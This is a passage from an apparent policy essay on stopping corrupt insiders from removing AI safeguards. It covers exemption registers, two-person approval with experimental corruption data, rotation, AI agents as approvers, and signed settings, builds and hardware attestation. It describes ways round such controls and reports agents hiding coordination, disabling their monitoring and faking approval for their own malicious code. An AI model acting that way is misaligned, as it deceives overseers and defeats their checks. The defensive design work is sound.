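The most worrying exemptions are those missing from the register. Staff can find them by regularly comparing the register with the settings in force. They should start from live traffic, because a list of systems may be incomplete. For example, a comparison limited to the systems listed in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report would have missed the company's human-feedback platforms.

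Microsoft says that when it stops storing a customer's prompts for abuse monitoring, the customer's account shows a property called ContentLogging with the value "false". An auditor with access to the accounts could search for every such value and ask for the matching approval.

A careful insider would enter the exemption in the register with a vague purpose, such as "partner testing", or add the entry only after a colleague started asking questions. A register that keeps every earlier version and the time of each edit makes backdating visible. Vague entries are harder to deal with unless the provider refuses to activate an exemption until its stated purpose is specific enough for someone uninvolved to check.

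The register is also valuable to criminals because it lists the accounts with the weakest safeguards, whose passwords are worth stealing, and the employees who can grant more exemptions. The provider should therefore limit who can read the whole register and record each time someone does.

When a provider exempts a customer from blocks, it needs to decide separately whether to log that customer's use. Anthropic normally requires everyone in its cyber program to accept data retention, but an organization that already has a data retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use the program's models internally with nothing retained. In October 2026, the program was available on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, only to organizations with such an exemption, so the customers with the fewest blocks on that platform also left the fewest records. The program was restricted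 in this way because Bedrock did not yet support the human review that it requires by default.

Even if Anthropic knows these organizations well, combining relaxed filters with no retention has the same effect as the flag behind the human-feedback gap. An insider could get both by asking one team for relaxed filters, citing security work, and another for no retention, citing privacy. Each request might look reasonable to the team that received it. Providers should treat the combination as a separate and more serious exemption, and look for customers that have both. OpenAI partly does this. Its cyber approval does not include zero data retention, and a project that uses GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention has to set up an additional arrangement called Private Safety Processing.

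### Expiry, renewal and revocation

Larkfield's exemption should end when its hospital contracts do, or after 90 days if that is sooner. Anthropic currently requires Defense Access customers to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and will stop allowing such keys on December 15, 2026. These rules limit what a thief can do with a stolen key, but not how long a corrupt approval remains useful. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish a standard end date for approvals.

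Short terms can greatly reduce the number of idle exemptions. Suppose a provider grants 40 exemptions a month, and half the customers need theirs for two months and half for a year. With one-year terms, 480 exemptions are live at any time, and 200 of them belong to customers who no longer need them. With three-month terms, and renewals for customers who still need them, 300 are live and only 20 are idle. The provider has to do 60 renewal reviews a month, but that seems worthwhile. Nobody at the customer is paying attention to an idle exemption, so an insider could sell it with less risk of being noticed.

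A bribed employee might change an exemption's end date instead of requesting a renewal. Staff can search for end dates that changed without a new review, and for requests that still got relaxed safeguards after the exemption ended.

At renewal, a reviewer who did not make the original decision should compare Larkfield's use with its stated purpose. If the firm said it would test hospitals but spent three weeks on power-station software, it may have a new client, in which case it should be able to produce the contract. If nine testers appear to work around the clock, they may be sharing or reselling access, or running automated scans. Someone arranging a corrupt renewal would probably reuse the old evidence, so a reference to a contract that has ended is a useful warning.

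A provider that revokes an exemption has to remove it everywhere the customer has access. Anthropic's customers can link up to ten Google Cloud projects or AWS accounts, so staff should confirm that the relaxed settings are gone from all of them. An insider might delay the cutoff, warn the customer, or restore the access later. Heavy use just before an unannounced revocation would suggest that someone had warned the customer. An insider could also demand money from an honest customer by threatening revocation, so customers need written reasons and somebody else to appeal to.

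### Vendors, subcontractors and shared accounts

The register should also include the reduced safeguards that partners often receive as part of a contract without anyone calling them exemptions. Since vendors' screening of Anthropic's feedback contractors proved too weak, a provider should set the screening standard itself and check a random sample of the vendor's files. Screening won't identify someone who becomes corrupt after being hired, so the provider should also restrict what contractors can access. For example, a contractor who compares two finished answers doesn't need an open-ended conversation with an unfiltered model.

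Subcontractors add people whom the provider has never assessed. In its cyber program, Anthropic asks outside testing firms to apply for themselves instead of working under a client's approval. OpenAI forbids customers to resell access with relaxed safeguards or pass it on to third parties. A provider could also forbid its own vendors to pass on access, and require that it approve each subcontractor by name before the subcontractor starts work. More active users than the vendor has listed, or logins from a country where it has no office, would suggest that someone has passed the access on.

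Shared accounts make bribery cheaper. If five people share a login and the vendor can only guess which of them was responsible, a 50 percent chance of punishing the right person falls to 10 percent. For the contractor in the earlier example, that lowers the price of a bribe from $20,000 to $4,000. Giving each person their own account and hardware security key costs far less than raising all five people's pay enough to offset that drop.

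The provider also needs a contractual right to audit its partners, sometimes without advance notice. Its staff should be able to see who at the partner has access, how the partner screened those people and what they did. Partners may hide problems for fear of losing the contract, so the provider could promise not to end it solely because a partner promptly reports a problem, and to end it if the partner conceals one.

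Audit rights matter most when the partner holds the only logs. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS normally keeps all Claude Fable 5 traffic on Bedrock for up to 30 days, may have its own staff review what the classifiers flag, and does not share the stored data with Anthropic, the model's developer. Google Cloud customers who use the same model must agree to share their data with Anthropic. Anthropic can therefore look for misuse itself on Google Cloud, but on Bedrock it relies more on AWS's reviewers.

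### Outside evaluators

Evaluators need deeper access than most customers. The best public attempt to assess the risks is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to rate kinds of access against kinds of security risk. A high rating means that the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder without it. These are the ratings for the four risks closest to the removal of safeguards, with a dash where the paper gives no rating.

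| What the evaluator can reach | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Compromised credentials | Access that outlasts permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | – | High | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, read only | – | Medium | Medium | – |
| Model internals, with changes | High | High | Medium | High |
| System settings | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | Medium | Low | Medium | – |
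| Evaluation data and results | Low | Medium | Medium | – |
| Tools and outside connections | – | Medium | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk overall, and that permission to ask it questions is among the least risky. Compromised credentials and leftover access make other attacks worse, so they recommend automatic expiry of credentials, a checklist for ending each engagement, and searches for dormant accounts. They assign the technical controls to the developer and most of the procedures and contract terms to the developer and evaluator jointly.

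The ratings are expert judgments, described as indicative, and Google supported the project. The matrix also has a gap when used to control exemptions. It sorts access by depth, but an evaluator who can only query the model is much more dangerous if the model has no classifiers. A provider using the matrix should record which safeguards are off as well as what the evaluator can reach.

Anthropic's own rules for evaluators followed the incidents of July 2026, in which models running without cyber safeguards reached real systems on the internet. On August 31, Anthropic said it had asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

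- **Isolation.** Tests run in a sealed computing environment with no internet access by default, and the evaluator keeps the API keys outside it. Staff verify this before every evaluation.
- **Trial runs.** Under close supervision, the evaluator has the model try to escape from the environment. It also confirms that each task is solvable, because models tend to look for a way around an impossible one.
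- **Scope.** Every prompt states the permitted targets and actions as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than telling the model that it has no access, which may be untrue.
- **Monitoring.** An automated monitor that knows the scope watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model goes outside it.

Anthropic follows the same practices internally and has promised similar ones for partners who use Mythos 5. These practices are well suited to accidents and misbehaving models, which were the problems in July. They would do less to stop a corrupt employee at the evaluator, who could use the keys outside an official test, when the evaluator's monitor isn't running. To detect that, Anthropic would have to check its own logs for traffic that matches no scheduled evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum recommends clearly scoped acceptable-use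 policies for outside testers, which would at least define misuse in advance.

### Do strict rules obstruct defenders and researchers?

Many security professionals would object that all this slows down the people who protect everyone else, and they have some evidence. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its product manager Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would go to an older model. Anthropic warns that approved customers may still get refusals. It aims to decide on Red Team Access applications within two weeks but says that high demand is slowing reviews.

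Customers can also lose access suddenly because of a government order rather than an exemption rule. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic cut off all customers to comply. Uren reports that cybersecurity experts feared this would keep defenders from using the best models to secure software.

Hurel and colleagues describe evaluators who struggle to get the information they need and developers whose policies on researcher access vary widely. They cite a warning that overly strict policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research". Long waits could also push honest applicants toward bribery, as arbitrary refusals may have done in Delhi.

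But most of the controls that make corruption harder don't make applicants wait. Larkfield notices the paperwork and the queue, but it would not notice that the provider keeps a register, compares it with live settings or calls some references twice. The provider can shorten the queue by hiring reviewers, and can match the amount of checking to the risk, as Anthropic does with its two-day target for Defense Access. Firms that respond to cyberattacks can apply before they have an emergency.

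The objection is stronger for people who work alone. Neither Anthropic's Red Team Access nor OpenAI's Red tier accepts applications from individuals, so a gifted independent researcher may get less access than a mediocre company. The rule has a purpose, because a company is easier to check than an individual and has more to lose. A provider could still let independent researchers work under the supervision of a university or an approved evaluator, with their own accounts and full logging.

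Researchers who criticize a provider depend on that provider for access, so a refusal may have nothing to do with security. Providers could let an outside reviewer hear appeals in these cases. They could also publish how many applications they refuse and how long decisions take, which would help their auditors see where applicants may be increasingly tempted to bribe staff.

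## Does requiring a second person stop it?

Larkfield's exemption needed approval from two people outside the sales team. Such a rule makes a corrupt removal harder, because a buyer who has bribed one employee still needs another to agree. How much harder depends on how the provider picks the second person and what that person does before agreeing.

### From safe-deposit boxes to federal controls

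*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for computer security. One of them, separation of privilege, holds that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one, because different people or organizations can hold the keys. Once they do, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people give the correct command.

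They also warned that finding out whether a user named O'Hara can get at a file takes more than checking whether he has access. Somebody must also check whether he can change the list of people who have access, and whether he can change the list of people who may change that list. Similarly, an engineer at an AI provider who can't approve exemptions, but can edit the list of approvers, could add themselves to it.

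David Clark and David Wilson took the idea further in 1987. They argued that businesses worry less about leaked secrets than about staff who falsify records, and that accountants already guarded against this by having one employee order goods, another record their arrival and a third authorize the payment. An employee who did all three could pay an invented supplier for goods that never came. Clark and Wilson closed O'Hara's loophole by barring whoever certifies a procedure from also carrying it out. They accepted that the defense fails when employees collude, and suggested choosing at random who performs each step.

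Nash and Poland, two British security specialists, replied that real businesses also use a more flexible version, called dynamic separation of duty. An employee can request some items and approve others, but never do both for the same item. This suits a small safeguards team that can't spare people for permanently separate jobs, but any two members could take turns approving each other's requests.

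The current US government version is in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalog from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Control AC-5 covers separation of duties, and STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists it for systems whose failure would have a moderate or high impact. AC-5 is meant to reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion", which means activity by people acting alone. Control AC-3(2) covers two-person approval for sensitive commands, and NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion less likely.

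### Which duties to split

A provider should assign different people to each step of an exemption: requesting it, approving it, deploying it on the serving system and reading the resulting logs.

| Duty | What this person should be unable to do | What a corrupt one could still do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Choose the approver | Submit a false or exaggerated case |
| Approve | Choose which requests to handle, or deploy the change | Pass a bad request that happens to arrive |
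| Deploy | Act without an approval, or edit the list of approvers | Apply a wider scope than the approvers agreed to, until someone compares the two |
| Read the logs | Change exemptions, or delete records | Ignore or close an alert |

Requiring one person to make the request and another to approve it does little by itself if customers can apply directly, because a bribed approver then needs no accomplice inside the provider. If the provider assigns each application at random to one of 20 approvers, the customer has a 5 percent chance of getting the bribed one. If approvers choose applications from a shared queue, the bribed approver can take that customer's application.

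Logs need separate administrators because whoever removes a safeguard has the most reason to hide the evidence. Under AC-5, staff who administer access control should therefore not also administer audit functions. The flag behind Anthropic's human-feedback gap broke this principle in software because it controlled both the blocking and the record of it. Tenable's *Dual Authorization* reproduces a related NIST control, under which two people must approve before anyone moves or deletes audit records.

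Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* adds that violations of separation of duties can span several systems, so an organization has to consider them together. A provider's exemption tool might stop engineers from approving their own requests, while the company directory lets them join the approvers' group. An auditor who checked only the exemption tool would miss the problem.

Anthropic already uses two-person approval to help protect its model weights. It is one of ten such controls listed by rud.is, which notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. But approval for access to the weights doesn't cover exemptions.

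### The arithmetic of collusion

Suppose 2 percent of staff would go along with a corrupt request. Nobody has measured the real share, but the reasoning is the same for any small share. An employee who has taken a bribe needs an approver. If the provider assigns one at random, the chance that the approver is also corruptible is one in 50.

If each approver independently has a 2% chance of being corruptible, an employee who is assigned one at random has a 2% chance of getting a corruptible approver. If the employee may choose among 20 approvers, the chance that at least one is corruptible is 1 − 0.98^20, or about one in three, even though the provider has the same staff and the same rule.

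| Number of approvers | Chance of a corruptible approver, assigned at random | Chance that the pool contains one, if the requester chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 10% |
| 20 | 2% | 33% |
| 50 | 2% | 64% |

Providers tend to enlarge the pool of approvers for good reasons, such as covering more time zones. This doesn't weaken security if approvers are assigned at random, but it makes collusion easier if requesters choose their own approver.

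The last column is the worst case because the requester, like any buyer, would also have to find the willing colleague before an honest one reported being asked. But someone who has worked with the approvers for years may know whom to ask.

Requesters can easily defeat random assignment of approvers if they can withdraw a request and resubmit it until they get an approver they want. A resubmitted request should therefore go back to the approver who saw it first.

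Adding approvers helps only as far as their decisions are independent. Two independent approvers would both be corruptible one time in 2,500. But suppose there is also a 5 percent chance that something sways all of them at once, such as a manager who wants the deal to go through. If *r* is the chance of this shared pressure, *q* the chance that any one approver is corruptible and *k* the number of approvers, the chance that all of them agree to a corrupt request is

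*r* + (1 − *r*) × *q*^*k*

With *r* at 5 percent and *q* at 2 percent, this comes to 6.9 percent for one approver and just over 5 percent for two. Ten approvers would still leave it at 5 percent. The provider would gain far more by choosing a second approver whom the manager can't influence.

### Approvers who share a boss

Shared pressure on two approvers probably comes most often from a manager they both report to, even if that manager never orders anything. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe leaders' willful ignorance of their subordinates' dishonesty as a primary form of corruption by collaboration. They give the example of Volkswagen, where top managers ignored a fraudulent method of making emissions look lower. Two approvers who know that their boss would rather not hear about a problem have little reason to raise one.

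At least one approver should therefore work in a different part of the company, where a different person decides their pay and promotion. Someone from security or legal would often do. A corrupt middle manager would then have to persuade somebody outside their own team. This can't prevent an override by the company's leaders, because the two reporting lines always meet somewhere, if only at the chief executive.

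An approver from another department may know too little about the technology to question a request, while a colleague on the same team may understand it well but be reluctant to refuse a friend. Using one of each is a sensible compromise, as long as either can stop the request.

### Do two officials take fewer bribes than one?

The arithmetic assumes that whether one approver is corruptible does not depend on what the other does. Experiments suggest that people influence each other a good deal, sometimes for the worse.

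*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schickora, 2011) tested the rule with 192 participants in Munich. In each of ten rounds, a briber could send up to 12 units of money to an official, and the experimenter tripled the amount. An official who accepted could then do the briber a favor. The favor was worth 16 units to the briber, cost the official 4 and took 24 from the public, which meant either other participants or a donation to Doctors Without Borders. In some groups one official decided, and in others two decided together.

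Either official in a pair could veto the dishonest choice. Each official first chose privately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute, and if they couldn't reach agreement, the honest choice stood.

| Who decided | Share of possible deals that ended corruptly |
|---|---|
| One official | 25% |
| Two officials, each receiving the full bribe | 47% |
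| Two officials splitting the bribe | 42% |

Splitting the bribe reduced corruption slightly, although bribers responded by offering more. It did not come close to offsetting the effect of deciding together.

The veto failed because the honest official often gave way. When the two officials first disagreed about whether to do the favor, the deal still went through in 73 percent of cases where each got the full bribe and 53 percent where they split it. Schickora read the messages and found that most were arguments for keeping the briber happy so that the money would continue. Only about 12 percent mentioned the harm to others.

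The pairs also tended to turn down small bribes and reward large ones, which taught the briber to pay more. In Schickora's statistical model, a bribe of 2 units has a 15 percent chance of success with one official and a 9 percent chance with two. A bribe of 9 units has a 64 percent chance with one official and an 89 percent chance with two. This is discouraging for AI providers because the buyers they should worry about most can afford large bribes.

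Schickora's figures also give providers a good reason to have approvers record their decisions separately, before they discuss the case, and to let a single refusal stop the request until someone produces new evidence. Both officials chose the corrupt option at the first, private vote in only 24 percent of cases where each got the full bribe, and in 22 percent where they split it. If one refusal had ended the matter, pairs would have been about as corrupt as single officials, or slightly less. This is only a rough guide, because people might vote differently if they knew there was no second round.

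Horten, in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, counts three experiments on the rule. Two, including Schickora's, found that it increased corruption, and one, by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), found that it reduced it. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch put the second person on the briber's side, which made no difference when participants played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Their result therefore applies more to the customer than to the provider's approvers. It offers some support for asking two people at the customer's organization to sign each application, which would take very little effort.

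Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, studied lying rather than bribery. One participant rolled a die in private and reported the number, and a partner saw the report and then did the same. If the two reports matched, each person earned the reported number in euros. Honest pairs would have matched in 16.7 percent of rounds. The pairs in the study reported a match in 81.5 percent, compared with 55 percent for people who rolled twice by themselves.

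Dishonesty also spread within pairs. Five of the 20 first players reported a six every time, and all five of their partners reported a match every time. Among the other 15 partners, only five did so.

When the second player earned a fixed euro whatever happened, matches fell to about 42 percent. A provider can give approvers less reason to go along with a request by making sure they gain nothing from approving it. But 42 percent is well above the 16.7 percent expected by chance, so some people lied purely to benefit their partner. An approver on a fixed salary may also approve a colleague's doubtful request just to be helpful.

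*Collaborative Dishonesty* (2021), a meta-analysis covering 10,923 participants, also found that people lie more when their partners lie and as a task goes on, and that they lie less when lying harms third parties. Approvers who understand that an exemption could help someone attack a hospital may therefore be more careful than approvers who see only a configuration change.

### Rotating the approvers

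*Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested whether rotating officials reduces bribery, a measure the German federal government had decided on for sensitive offices. In each of 30 rounds, a firm could offer an official a bribe. The official could accept it and then choose either an honest decision or one that helped the firm and harmed everyone else in the session. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3 percent chance that both players would lose all their earnings and have to stop playing. Some firms faced the same official throughout, while others met a randomly chosen one each round.

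*Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (Abbink, 2004) reports that with rotation, the average bribe fell by 44 percent and the share of decisions that harmed the public fell from 43.3 percent to 14.3 percent. Firms could no longer reward a helpful official in the next round, and officials did fewer favors even after accepting money.

In later experiments, rotation mostly made officials less responsive to bribes, but its effect on how often firms offered them varied. In Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, officials had committed themselves to returning favors. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* found that officials in both countries returned the favor for a bribe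 less often when they dealt with strangers. German firms anticipated this and offered bribes less often.

These experiments separate the official from the briber, whereas NIST advises rotating the people who approve together, which separates colleagues. The evidence therefore supports NIST's advice only indirectly, but the reasoning is similar, because two approvers who always work together have time to learn whether they can trust each other with a secret.

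Rotation helps most when a corrupt scheme needs several approvals. Suppose 2 percent of a provider's approvers are corruptible and the rest would always refuse a corrupt exemption, which needs an initial approval and four renewals. If one approver handles all five, the scheme has a 2 percent chance of succeeding. If the provider draws a new approver each time, the chance is about three in a billion. Rotation doesn't help if the buyer needs only one approval, because the chance is 2 percent either way. Rotation is therefore more effective when exemptions are short and need renewing more often.

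Rotation has drawbacks that Abbink's experiment did not include, such as the need to train new approvers and the loss of experience. A new approver may not notice that a customer's story has changed since last year. A provider can reduce this loss by giving each new approver the full file of earlier decisions.

### How far to trust a laboratory game

Researchers use these games because field evidence is hard to get. Abbink points out that nobody can easily measure corruption before and after a reform, and that reforms often follow a scandal that has already made everyone more careful. Serra adds, in a set of slides, that experiments let researchers vary things they could not deliberately vary in the real world.

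The games are good evidence about mechanisms. They show that a veto can fail when people discuss a decision, that people are more likely to lie together when they share the profit, and that they trade corrupt favors partly because they expect to meet again. A provider should account for all three when it designs an approval process.

These experiments are poor evidence about rates of corruption outside the laboratory. Schickora's participants earned about €14 on average, and none of them risked a career or prison. Nobody could be caught, and an honest official had no way to report the other one. At an AI provider, a second approver could also be a witness, and under the bribe-price formula the buyer would have to pay two people. *Collaborative Dishonesty* also found more lying in laboratories than in field studies. Schickora's results suggest that having two people decide together may add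 much less protection than it appears to, but they don't justify going back to a single approver.

### Approving without looking

Most bad approvals probably don't involve bribing the approver. An honest approver who doesn't look closely is just as useful to a corrupt requester as a bribed one, and much easier to find.

If honest approvers spot only 30 percent of well-prepared corrupt requests, such a request sent to a randomly chosen approver succeeds about 71 percent of the time. Corruptible approvers account for only two of those 71 percentage points. If honest approvers spotted 80 percent, the success rate would fall to about 22 percent.

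Adding a second approver can even let more corrupt requests through. Each approver may become less careful, assuming that the other has done the checking. If each spots only 10 percent of corrupt requests, about 81 percent would get past both, compared with 71 percent for the single, more careful approver. Providers can guard against this by giving each approver a separate task. One might call the customer's references while the other compares the requested scope with the contract, and each would sign only for their own task.

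Approvers also become careless when nearly everything they see is legitimate. If one request in 1,000 is corrupt and an approver handles 40 a month, they will see a corrupt one about every two years. A provider can give approvers more practice by occasionally submitting decoy requests, each with a flaw that a careful reader should notice. It should tell approvers that it does this. Decoys also let the provider measure how many bad requests get through, which it would otherwise have to guess. The provider should respond to missed decoys with better training and smaller workloads rather than punishment, because approvers who fear being punished for one miss will start refusing legitimate customers.

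Saltzer and Schroeder argued that people apply protections correctly only when the interface is easy to use and matches how they think about what they are protecting, a principle they called psychological acceptability. An approver who sees a line of code with a changed value has to work out what it means, and may give up. It would be better to show a sentence such as "This turns off the cyber classifier for nine people at Larkfield for 90 days." The serving software should generate that sentence from the actual change, because a corrupt requester could write a misleading one.

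The number of requests also matters. A provider that demands two approvals for every trivial change will teach its staff to approve requests hastily, so it should reserve the rule for changes that weaken a safeguard, reduce its logging, or alter who may approve. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, which gives people only the access their work requires, similarly reduces the number of places an auditor has to examine.

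### Emergency access

Two-person approval can be dangerous when speed matters, and NIST tells organizations to consider this risk where public safety depends on an immediate response. NIST also describes an audited override, which lets people in specified roles bypass an access control under conditions the organization has defined in advance, such as a threat to human life or to the organization's ability to do critical work.

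An AI provider might need emergency access if a faulty update made a classifier block every customer overnight, when only one engineer was on duty. A corrupt engineer could wait for such an emergency, or cause one, and use it to explain why they removed the safeguard. If the buyer needed only a few answers, an hour without the safeguard might be enough.

The provider can limit this by requiring a second person only for changes that weaken safeguards. One engineer should be able to cut off a customer, restore an earlier version of a classifier or make the filters stricter without asking anyone. Engineers can handle most emergencies this way, though some customers may lose service for a while. An engineer should need a second person's approval to serve a model without its classifiers, and the provider can keep someone on call to give it. There should be no emergency route for exempting a single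 customer, except perhaps for an organization that is under attack and has already passed vetting.

When someone uses the override, it should immediately alert several people and expire within hours. The next day, a reviewer whom the engineer did not choose should examine what happened, including which customers sent requests while it was active. One use may be reasonable, but an engineer who uses it five times in a year, when colleagues on the same rota use it once, should have to explain why.

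### AI agents as the second person

AI agents now write and review software changes, so a provider might use one as the second approver. An agent reads every request in full, doesn't get tired and has no debts for a buyer to exploit. But the threat of losing a job can't deter it, and anyone who can change its instructions can change its decision. If the requester wrote those instructions, the agent's approval isn't an independent check.

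Two copies of one model are not independent checks because they have the same weights, so a request that misleads one will often mislead the other. If a model misses 10 percent of bad changes, two independent reviewers with that error rate would both miss only 1 percent. But if half of the model's misses come from blind spots that every copy shares, two copies would still both miss about 5 percent, and more copies would hardly help. A model from another company should share fewer blind spots, though probably still some, since developers train on much of the same public text.

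A dishonest employee with access to the same model that the reviewing agent uses could also try different wordings until one got approval, then submit only that version. Doing this with a human approver would raise suspicion. A provider should therefore keep the reviewing agent's exact instructions away from the people whose requests it reviews, and log any attempt to test it.

Agents can also cooperate in ways their operators did not intend. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated through a hidden message board and worked together to conceal what they had done. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

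One actor can also use two accounts, which the approval system would count as two people. Claude Mythos 5 did this in the UK AI Security Institute's July test, when it faked approval for its own malicious code. According to rud.is, it had registered accounts through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, to get around sign-up checks. A human insider could do something similar with a personal account and a service account, or by telling one agent to request a change and another to approve it.

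To prevent one employee from supplying both approvals, the provider should tie every account and agent to a named employee who is responsible for it, and count employees instead of accounts. Two agents tied to the same employee would then count as one approver. Agents should not be able to create accounts or edit the list of approvers. The provider can still let an agent block a request or refer it to a human, since a mistaken refusal delays a customer while a mistaken approval may remove a safeguard. The human approver should decide before seeing the agent's decision, because an approver who just repeats it adds no independent check.

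## Can the serving system itself refuse an unauthorized change?

Approvers can stop only the changes that reach them. An engineer who can log in to a server and edit a setting by hand can skip approval, even if the company's rules require it. A provider can address this by building its servers to reject any change that arrives without approval.

One check of this kind is not enough, because an insider who can't forge an approval may be able to replace the program that checks for it. Providers therefore need a series of defenses, each protecting the one before it.

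| Defense | What it prevents | What an insider would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Signed settings | Editing a safeguard's setting by hand | The approvers' signatures, or the power to change whose signatures count |
| Approved builds | Swapping the serving software for a version without the checks | A harmful change that passes review, or control of the build system |
| No standing access | Altering the software while it runs | An accepted reason to log in, or the emergency route |
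| Hardware attestation | Running the model on a machine with other software | The power to edit the list of approved software, or physical access to the machine |
| Public log of releases | Secretly making a special version for one customer | A weakness in a version that everybody can inspect |

### Signed settings

Serving software usually reads its settings from a file or database, and anyone with write access can change them. Suppose instead that the servers accept Larkfield's exemption only with digital signatures from two approvers. Each approver creates a signature with a private key that nobody else holds, and the server checks it with a matching public key, which can't create signatures. A signature is valid only for the exact text the approver signed. If someone later changes nine testers to 90, or moves the end date, the signatures no longer match and the cyber classifier stays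 on.

A signed exemption remains valid until its end date, even if the provider revokes it early, so servers also need a current list of revoked exemptions. If a server goes more than a few hours without being able to get the list, it should treat every exemption as revoked.

A provider can also keep its safeguard settings in the same system as its source code, where every change has an author, a date and a reviewer. Anthropic runs an automated review of changes to its infrastructure code before merging them into the main version. Settings that staff can change elsewhere, such as on an internal administration page, do not go through this kind of review. An auditor should ask for a list of every setting that can weaken a safeguard, then try to change a few of them without a signature.

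### Approved builds

A build system turns source code into a program that servers can run, called a build. An insider who could put a private build on the servers could leave the signature check out of it.

Google defends against unauthorized changes with a check called Binary Authorization for Borg. Borg is the system that starts programs across Google's data centers. Before Borg starts a program, the check confirms that the program came from reviewed source code and that Google's own build system produced it. Google created the check partly to limit what its employees could do alone. Teams can also run it in a mode that records violations without blocking them. This mode helps while a team is introducing the check, but a provider that left it on would find out what an insider had run only afterwards.

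In 2021 Google used this experience to propose SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a public framework for judging how far to trust a build. At the first level, each build comes with a record of the source code and process that produced it. At the second, a hosted build service signs the record. At the third, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the programmers who use the service. If a provider met the third level, an insider would find it hard to forge the record but could still submit harmful source code, which SLSA covers in a separate set of levels.

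The build system is an attractive target because someone who controls it can add code that no reviewer has seen. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI provider Anthropic, recommends reproducible builds as one defense. Two parties build the same source code separately and compare the results, which should be identical. An insider would then have to corrupt both build systems in the same way to avoid detection.

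Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists a similarly named control, "binary allowlisting", which the company describes as allowing only approved software on employees' devices. This helps keep malware off those devices, but it doesn't determine what the model's servers run.

### Access to running machines

Someone with administrator rights can alter an approved program after it has started. Providers can reduce this risk by removing standing access, so that engineers must request access to a particular machine for a limited time and give a reason.

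Suppose 40 engineers can log in to the serving machines at any hour. Together they have about 29,200 hours of access a month. If each instead requests five one-hour sessions a month, the total falls to 200 hours, less than 1 percent of the original. Reviewers could realistically read the records of 200 sessions, and an insider would have to invent a reason for access that matched the records.

Automated accounts need the same treatment. An engineer who can edit a script that runs with administrator rights effectively has those rights, even if the engineer's own account has none.

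Anthropic makes staff with privileged cloud accounts prove their identity again every hour, and its systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations. Both measures mainly help against thieves with stolen credentials, since a bribed engineer can log in again each hour from the office.

### Hardware attestation

An administrator who fully controls a server might disable its checks and make it report that nothing had changed. Attestation makes that report hard to fake. As the server starts, its hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it is loading and signs the fingerprint with a key that staff can't extract. Anyone who trusts the hardware's manufacturer can then check what the server loaded.

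This only produces evidence. To stop an unauthorized server from working, the provider can encrypt the model's weights and give the decryption key only to servers that pass the check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the exchange roughly as follows:

1. The server starts a program inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory even the machine's operating system can't read.
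2. The program sends its signed fingerprint to a separate key service, along with a temporary public key.
3. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
4. If they match, the key service encrypts the weights' key so that only this program can read it.
5. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* sets out much the same sequence for machines that use the company's AI chips.

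Both designs are meant to keep weights and users' data secret, but a provider could also use them to protect safeguards. If the approved software includes the blocking classifier and the code that checks exemptions, a server missing either one never receives the key, so it can't run the model at all.

An insider's best remaining target is the list of approved software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit the rules for releasing keys can effectively decrypt the weights, however strict the current rules are. The provider also has to remove old software from the list, because an insider who can't add a new program might use an old one with a known flaw. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until a server needs to load the weights. This would suit helpful-only models, because few people need them and most tests can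 be scheduled.

Attestation has to cover the weights as well as the software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a loading program that works with many models, so the program's fingerprint doesn't show whether it has loaded the public model or a helpful-only one. A provider can solve this by encrypting each model with a different key and giving customer-facing servers only the keys for public models.

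Services that advertise attestation may leave such gaps open. Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, checked a service offered through Venice, an AI company that promises private inference. He could verify the chain through its second step, but the hardware had not measured the weights or the serving software. The gateway also assembled its code each time it started, instead of running a fixed program whose fingerprint outsiders could check. If somebody had given an administrator a way to log in, the attestation would not have revealed it. Bednar still thought customers got substantially more evidence than usual. An auditor should ask exactly what the fingerprint covers before giving a provider credit for attestation.

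### Public logs of released software

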